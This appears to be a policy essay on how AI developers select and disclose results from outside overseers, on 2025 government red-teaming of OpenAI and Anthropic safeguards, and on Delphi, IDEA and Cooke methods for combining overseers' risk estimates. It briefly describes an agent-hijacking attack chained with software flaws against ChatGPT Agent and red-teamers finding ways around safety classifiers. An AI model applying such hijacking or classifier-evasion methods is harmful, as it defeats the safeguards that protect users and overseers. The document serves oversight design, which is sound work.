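Suppose a lenient overseer clears 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, a moderate one clears 90% and 20%, and a strict one clears 75% and 5%. Their clearances multiply the odds of safety by 1.9, 4.5 and 15. The official again requires odds of better than 10 to 1, and the developer knows no more about its model than the official does. It should approach the most lenient overseer whose clearance would be enough:

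| Share of the developer's models that are safe | Overseer it should approach | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lenient | 90.5% |
| 80% | Moderate | 76% |
| 50% | Strict | 40% |

A developer that goes to a friendly overseer doesn't necessarily have a bad model. Lerner and Tirole find that more attractive proposals go to friendlier certifiers. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole report supporting evidence from bodies that set technical standards, where the friendlier bodies tended to have the better standards.

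The result depends on officials knowing how lenient each overseer is. If they mistook the lenient overseer for the moderate one, the developer in the middle row would switch to the lenient one, and officials would release models at odds of 7.6 to 1 while believing the odds were 18 to 1. Officials could easily make this mistake with new auditors that have no public record.

Certifiers may also have their own reasons to hide rejections. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) point out in *Fear of Rejection?* that applicants want to avoid the stigma of failing, and that secrecy can increase a certifier's market power. An AI auditor that announced every failure could lose clients to one that didn't.

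### Persuading one overseer to persuade the rest

A developer that needs approval from several bodies may have to convince only one of them. Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole's *Consensus building* (2007) models a sponsor who needs every member of a committee to approve a project. The sponsor decides which members get a detailed report, which takes effort to study. A member without the report has to reject the project or approve it on trust.

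Suppose overseers A and B must both approve an AI model. Each gains 1 point if a model that meets its own standard is released and loses 10 if one that doesn't is released, so it will approve a model on trust only if it is at least 10/11 (about 90.9%) confident that the model meets its standard. Both expect 90% of such models to meet A's standard and 85% to meet B's, and any model that meets B's standard also meets A's.

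If the developer gives access only to A, A approves 90% of the time. When A approves, B can work out that the model has a 94.4% (0.85/0.90) chance of meeting B's standard, so B approves without seeing any evidence. If the developer gives access only to B, the developer succeeds 85% of the time.

B is behaving sensibly, because approving on trust earns it an average of 0.85 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.35 points, which is better than rejecting everything. But if B could examine the model, it would earn an average of 0.85 points, less the effort of the examination. The developer's choice of whom to admit therefore lowers B's average by up to half a point, even though nobody has hidden or misreported a result.

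Not every friendly overseer is useful to the developer. If 95% of models met A's standard, A's approval would leave B only 89.5% confident, and B would refuse to follow it. An overseer so enthusiastic that it wouldn't examine the model wouldn't help either.

This strategy works only if the overseers want similar things. If A's approval isn't evidence about what B cares about, B has no reason to follow it.

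### Deciding when the testing ends

Even a developer that publishes everything can choose when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an applicant who pays for research, reports all of it and decides when to ask for approval. The applicant stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to win approval.

Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, tests are free, and the official approves a model once the odds that it is safe reach 10 to 1. The developer keeps testing until the odds reach that level or the results show beyond doubt that the model is unsafe. Every safe model eventually passes, and so do 10% of the unsafe ones, so out of 100 models the official releases 50 safe and 5 unsafe. If the official gains 1 point for each safe release and loses 10 points for each unsafe one, the total is 50 − 50 = 0, the same as for releasing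 nothing, so only the developer gains from the tests.

If the official had committed in advance to odds of 99 to 1, an average of about 0.5 unsafe models would get through, and the score would be about 45. Real tests are expensive, though, and Henry and Ottaviani find that applicants give up sooner when they face a higher standard, including on some good projects. The evaluator does best by committing in advance to a more lenient standard than it would apply case by case. If research is expensive enough, society can even do better by letting the applicant decide when to ask for a final answer.

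American drug regulation went through similar stages. Companies once decided for themselves when to sell a new drug. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, Congress gave the FDA more power. The agency gradually became able to demand more evidence. Changes in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, gave it more control over trials, and it can now set the standard before the research starts. Voluntary testing of AI models is closer to the early stage, because most overseers can't make a developer give them more access.

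The model's results would be the same if the applicant saw the findings privately and could prove any findings it disclosed, but only if the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. An official who knows that a developer tested for ten weeks but published only two weeks of results can draw conclusions about the other eight weeks.

These theories assume that the audience correctly adjusts for the developer's incentives. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants could manipulate a sample to win approval from others. The manipulation largely matched the theory's predictions, but the behaviour of the people evaluating the results departed from them significantly. This is a reason to require disclosure from developers instead of relying on evaluators' scepticism.

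### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described its work with the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI. Both companies gave the testers unusually deep access but divided the work differently.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the American centre tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on someone's behalf. The centre had early access and later tested the released version. It found two new software flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

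The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed weaknesses as the institute reported them, and the institute tested again.

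This division made good use of each team's skills and probably found more flaws than two general reviews would have. But the account describes only one institute working on each problem, so readers can't tell whether the other would have found the same flaws. An official shouldn't count the work as two opinions on either question.

The institutes' work overlapped more at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They found several kinds of weakness, one of which led the company to redesign part of the system. Anthropic attributes the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, so readers can't tell whether one institute confirmed the other's discoveries,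 missed them or added new ones.

Anthropic also gave the testers its list of known vulnerabilities so they could look in promising places "rather than searching blindly". This saves time, but it may send both teams to the same places. The company could have withheld the list from one team until that team finished its own search.

Both companies chose what to put in these accounts, and both admitted that outsiders had beaten their safeguards. But a flaw is easier to admit after it has been fixed, and most of the flaws they described had led to repairs, though Anthropic mentioned one recent attack that it was still using to improve its defences. The accounts are good evidence that the institutes found real problems, but they can't show how many others remained.

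### How the terms of access change the result

The Frontier Model Forum says developers bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary". A developer can have sound security reasons for limiting what assessors see, but the developer is then the one judging how much they need.

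The amount of time testers have greatly affects how much a clean result means. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance each day of finding a serious flaw in an unsafe model. The tester would find one 41% of the time in five days and 85% of the time in 18 days. If the tester never raises false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.7 after five days and 6.7 after 18. To interpret a report of "no serious flaws found", readers need to know how likely the tester was to find a flaw if the model was unsafe.

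Overseers' findings also depend on which version of the model they test. If one overseer objects to an early version and another clears a later one, they may disagree, or the developer may have fixed the flaw in between. An overseer that tests a model without safeguards can correctly call it dangerous, while another that tests the finished product correctly finds it hard to misuse. A developer that published only the second finding would be accurate, but only about the model with its safeguards in place.

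Deep access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI points out that the British testers had inside information and that it had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for real attackers to discover. The flaws were still worth fixing, but an official shouldn't compare them directly with the results of a tester who had only public access.

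It is sensible for a developer to divide questions among overseers according to their expertise. But the developer is selecting for favorable answers if it passes over an overseer, or withholds a question, because it expects an unwelcome answer or has already received one. To tell the two apart, outsiders would want to know whether the developer assigned the work before seeing any results, whether every serious risk had a tester, and whether all the findings were made public.

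Whether a company grants access doesn't by itself show its motive. A company might turn an overseer away because it fears the result, is short of time, doubts the overseer's security or has had a request from a government. Some British officials suspected such a request in the case of Claude Mythos 5.1. Some assessors work mainly as extra staff for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, describes outside experts who design specialised tests for a developer's internal use rather than to check its claims.

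Developers have good reason to read an overseer's report before publication, because it may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But a right to block the report would let a developer hide objections, as in the three-overseer example. A safer agreement would let the developer remove specific details by a fixed date. The overseer could still always say that it had tested the model, whether it had objected, and whether it had left anything out.

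The timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. For about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the public had OpenAI's account but not UK AISI's or SecureBio's.

### What the rules of 2026 require

The European Union comes closest to requiring full disclosure. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers, and companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the office any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. But those reports go only to the office, and if an evaluator stopped before writing a report, the company would have none to send.

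California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. A summary gives readers much less information than the evaluators' own findings would. The other American arrangements and the British ones remain voluntary.

None of these arrangements clearly requires a developer to show every overseer what the others found, or to list every overseer it approached. Requiring full publication could backfire while testing is voluntary, because a developer that expected a bad result could avoid the test. To prevent this, access would also have to be compulsory, at least for the most capable models.

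A register of tests would be a more modest step, recording the overseer, the model version, the question and the dates. Each test would be entered when it began, so that a developer couldn't quietly drop one that was going badly. Overseers could set up the register without a new law, but a developer could make secrecy a condition of access, and a small nonprofit would find that hard to refuse.

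## Structured methods for combining overseers' judgments

Even if developers hid nothing, officials would still have to combine several overseers' findings. The overseers can judge privately, exchange evidence and then judge privately again. Keeping the first judgments private stops overseers from copying each other, and sharing evidence lets them correct each other's mistakes. Researchers in other fields have developed two methods of this kind, Delphi and the IDEA protocol. They have also developed Cooke's classical model, a scoring system for deciding how much weight each judge should get.

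### Delphi

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classical version in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. A facilitator asks the panel which issues matter and turns the replies into a questionnaire. Each member privately answers with numbers. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and asks anyone whose answer fell outside that range to explain it anonymously. Members then revise their answers. The process repeats until the answers settle, usually after about three rounds, and the facilitator takes the final average or median as the group's estimate.

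Anonymity lets members contradict a famous colleague, or change their minds, without embarrassment. Answers can still differ after they stop changing between rounds, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when members have good reasons to disagree.

Their review found Delphi more accurate than averaging the estimates of people who never interact in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The first result is weaker than it looks, because only five of the 12 studies reported significant improvements and the other seven gave qualified support. Many experiments also used students and general-knowledge questions, such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review by the same researchers, found no consistent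 evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

Delphi seems to work best when members see each other's reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people the group's average, others the reasons behind the estimates, and the rest no feedback. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their answers, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. An overseer that sends the others only a number therefore leaves out its reasons, which are the most useful part.

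### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Members first study the evidence and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the members discuss why the answers differ. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, averaging means that members don't have to reach a consensus.

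Members of an IDEA group talk to each other, unlike members of a Delphi panel. This makes misunderstandings easier to clear up, but a persuasive speaker can sway the group even though the estimates are anonymous.

Averaging overseers' estimates can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one overseer thinks there is a 10–20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and another puts it at 60–80%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 35–50%, which neither believes. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes an alternative that draws equally from each expert's full range of beliefs, which would show the official two separate clusters. The primer reports mixed evidence on which method is more accurate.

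The evidence for IDEA is encouraging but thinner than for Delphi. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped experts predict which scientific findings other teams could reproduce. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. Researchers could check the answers in those tests, but judgments about AI models often can't be checked in this way.

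### Cooke's classical model

Rowe and Wright recommend giving all experts equal weight, because good records of past accuracy are rare and people's ratings of their own expertise are unreliable. Roger Cooke's method creates such a record by also asking experts calibration questions, whose answers only the analysts know.

For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the first number, nine between the first and second, nine between the second and third, and one above the third.

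To score an expert, let p be the expected share of answers in each of these four groups and s the actual share. The gap between them is:

D = the sum, over the four groups, of s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance. Analysts find it by comparing 2 × 20 × D with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The informativeness score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Here are two invented overseers:

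| | True values in each group | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Overseer B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.16 |

B gives narrower ranges, but the true value falls outside them in six of 20 cases instead of the expected two. A therefore gets about 86% of the total weight. Analysts can also set a minimum score and give no weight to anyone below it, as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains.

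Luck strongly affects these weights. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, one will get at least twice the other's weight about half the time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few to judge calibration. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

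### Do earned weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the studies, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27.

That paper also points out two problems with the comparison. Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the same formula that set the weights, and on the same calibration questions. Suppose five overseers each answer 70% of questions correctly on average. On a ten-question test, the top scorer will average about 8.6 correct answers. An official who gave that overseer all the weight would seem to have gained a lot, but on ten new questions the overseer would average seven, like the others.

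A fairer test, cross-validation, sets the weights on some questions and checks them on the rest. With only ten questions, setting aside five for the check leaves five to set the weights, which makes the weights even noisier, while setting aside two leaves little to check them against. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a poor result shows that performance weights don't work or that too few questions were used to set them. Researchers are also still refining the scoring. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for calibration questions that depend on each other.

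Performance weights are probably most useful when a panel may include a very poor judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compared Cooke's performance weights with equal weights on panels of language models. Equal weights did well when every model was strong, but Cooke's weights did better when some models were unreliable. National institutes probably differ less in reliability than those models did, so equal weights may be good enough for combining their judgments.

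### Uses on AI risk

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in which the nonprofit SaferAI tried IDEA on hacking risks. The participants included staff from UK AISI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who took part as individuals. The researchers asked participants to imagine a criminal group with a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then showed participants five hacking tasks, one at a time, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

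The researchers published individual estimates from seven people, two of whom left partway through. On the first four tasks, half of the 24 revisions were one percentage point or less, and only six were five points or more. In the largest, on the first task, one expert went from 75% to 30%. This lowered the average for that task from 35% to 28%, while the median stayed at 28%.

The experts worked in two groups. On the fourth task, discussion drove the groups further apart:

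| Average estimate | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (three people) | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Group B (two people) | 33.5% | 33.0% |

Group A thought a model that could solve such hard tasks would greatly help unskilled criminals, while Group B thought the tasks were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but a single group would probably have given a misleading impression of agreement. Dividing a panel in two is an easy way to see how much its answer depends on who talked to whom.

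Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used IDEA again in a longer study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated how AI models of increasing ability would change each part of a ransomware attack, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They disagreed more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the model could solve harder tasks. The researchers advised against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

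*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these exercises, a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Only 12 said they worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments.

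On average, the panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 12% if they took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of such a catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk management systems. But they caution that the panel members were specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer.

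Their results include the final estimates but not how far the experts moved between rounds. The survey form also came pre-filled with people's earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged changes. None of these three studies had experts judge a particular model before its release.

### Four overseers and one threshold

Suppose a developer must add stronger safeguards to a model that can break into a specified simulated company network without human help in at least five of ten attempts. The official in charge will require the safeguards if the chance that the model meets this threshold is above 25%. Four overseers test the model in different ways and privately estimate that chance at 10%, 15%, 20% and 70%.

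An official who relies on the average, about 29%, will require the safeguards, but one who relies on the median, 17.5%, won't. If the fourth overseer had said 99%, the average would have risen to 36% and the median would not have changed. The median therefore protects well against one overseer misreading the question, but it is a poor way to notice a discovery that only one overseer has made.

A better rule is to find out why the fourth overseer disagrees before combining anything:

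| What happens next | Revised estimates | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares evidence, and all move halfway to the average | 19%, 22%, 24%, 49% | 29% | 23% |
| The others reproduce the fourth overseer's attack | 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | 70% | 67.5% |
| The fourth overseer's test had leaked a password | 10%, 15%, 20%, 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the first row, the overseers look closer to agreement but have learned nothing, as in the experiments where people saw only each other's estimates. In the other two rows, the evidence resolves the question, with opposite answers, and the average and median lead to the same decision within each row.

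The rule should also apply to unusually low estimates, since one overseer might have noticed a fault in a test that the others trust. If the fourth overseer's evidence is classified, an official with the right clearance could examine it. If nobody can resolve the disagreement in time, the official should probably require the safeguards, because adding them unnecessarily is likely to do less harm than releasing a dangerous model without them.

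### What these methods can't repair

None of these methods removes the effect of shared evidence. Rowe and Wright mention an experiment in which the members of each group all had the same information, so they could not learn anything new from discussion. If the three low estimates in the example all came from one contractor's test, an official could treat them as a single estimate of 15%, which would raise the average to 42.5%. Cooke's weights wouldn't correct for this, because three overseers could each score well on the calibration questions and still make the same mistake about the model.

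Calibration questions can also measure the wrong skill. For example, overseers could be asked to predict how many tasks in a new benchmark a model will solve, and they would learn the answer within days. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be poor at judging what real criminals could do with the model, which is what SaferAI's two groups disagreed about.

A badly framed question can ruin the results of any method. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. In SaferAI's workshop, participants asked whether the question meant solving a task once or every time, and the researchers had to discard the answers of two people who misunderstood it. Four overseers could give different estimates because some are judging the model with its safeguards on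 and others with them off. They should agree on the exact wording before anyone gives an estimate.

### Time pressure and scoring

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) blame the slow spread of structured methods on a lack of examples that work under tight limits on time and money. SaferAI's workshop allowed only 15 minutes per task, which its researchers listed as a weakness. Their longer study could require 50 estimates from each expert for a single type of attack, and they wrote that such work takes weeks or months.

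Overseers with 18 days, as SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra, could run a short version with one or two questions. They could agree on the wording on the first day, seal their estimates on the tenth and exchange evidence immediately afterward. That would leave about five days to check any outlier and revise their estimates, and three for the developer to respond. Repeating an unusual test would probably take longer than all the meetings combined.

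AI models could produce estimates faster, and SaferAI tried this by having a language model play five experts. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones and were more certain, especially about the most capable AI. They might help draft questions or suggest objections, but letting them replace the overseers' own judgments would be risky.

Governments may be reluctant to let anyone score their institutes, because a low score could embarrass an institute or leave it with no influence. Panels in other fields have reduced this problem with anonymity. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel using Cooke's method in which the analysts showed individual judgments and weights without names. Anonymity would give less protection to a group of only four overseers.

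Calibration questions also need experts to write them. In a study of an oyster parasite, *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, two international experts helped write the 15 calibration questions and so couldn't join the panel. The 18 panel members answered the questions individually before a workshop, where they first discussed whether the questions were fair. AI testing has so few specialists that losing two from a panel could outweigh the benefit of scoring the rest.

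Institutes might agree to be scored if each received its own score privately and nobody used the scores as weights. They could then correct their overconfidence without risking a public ranking. Officials could weight the overseers' estimates equally and investigate any that were far from the rest.
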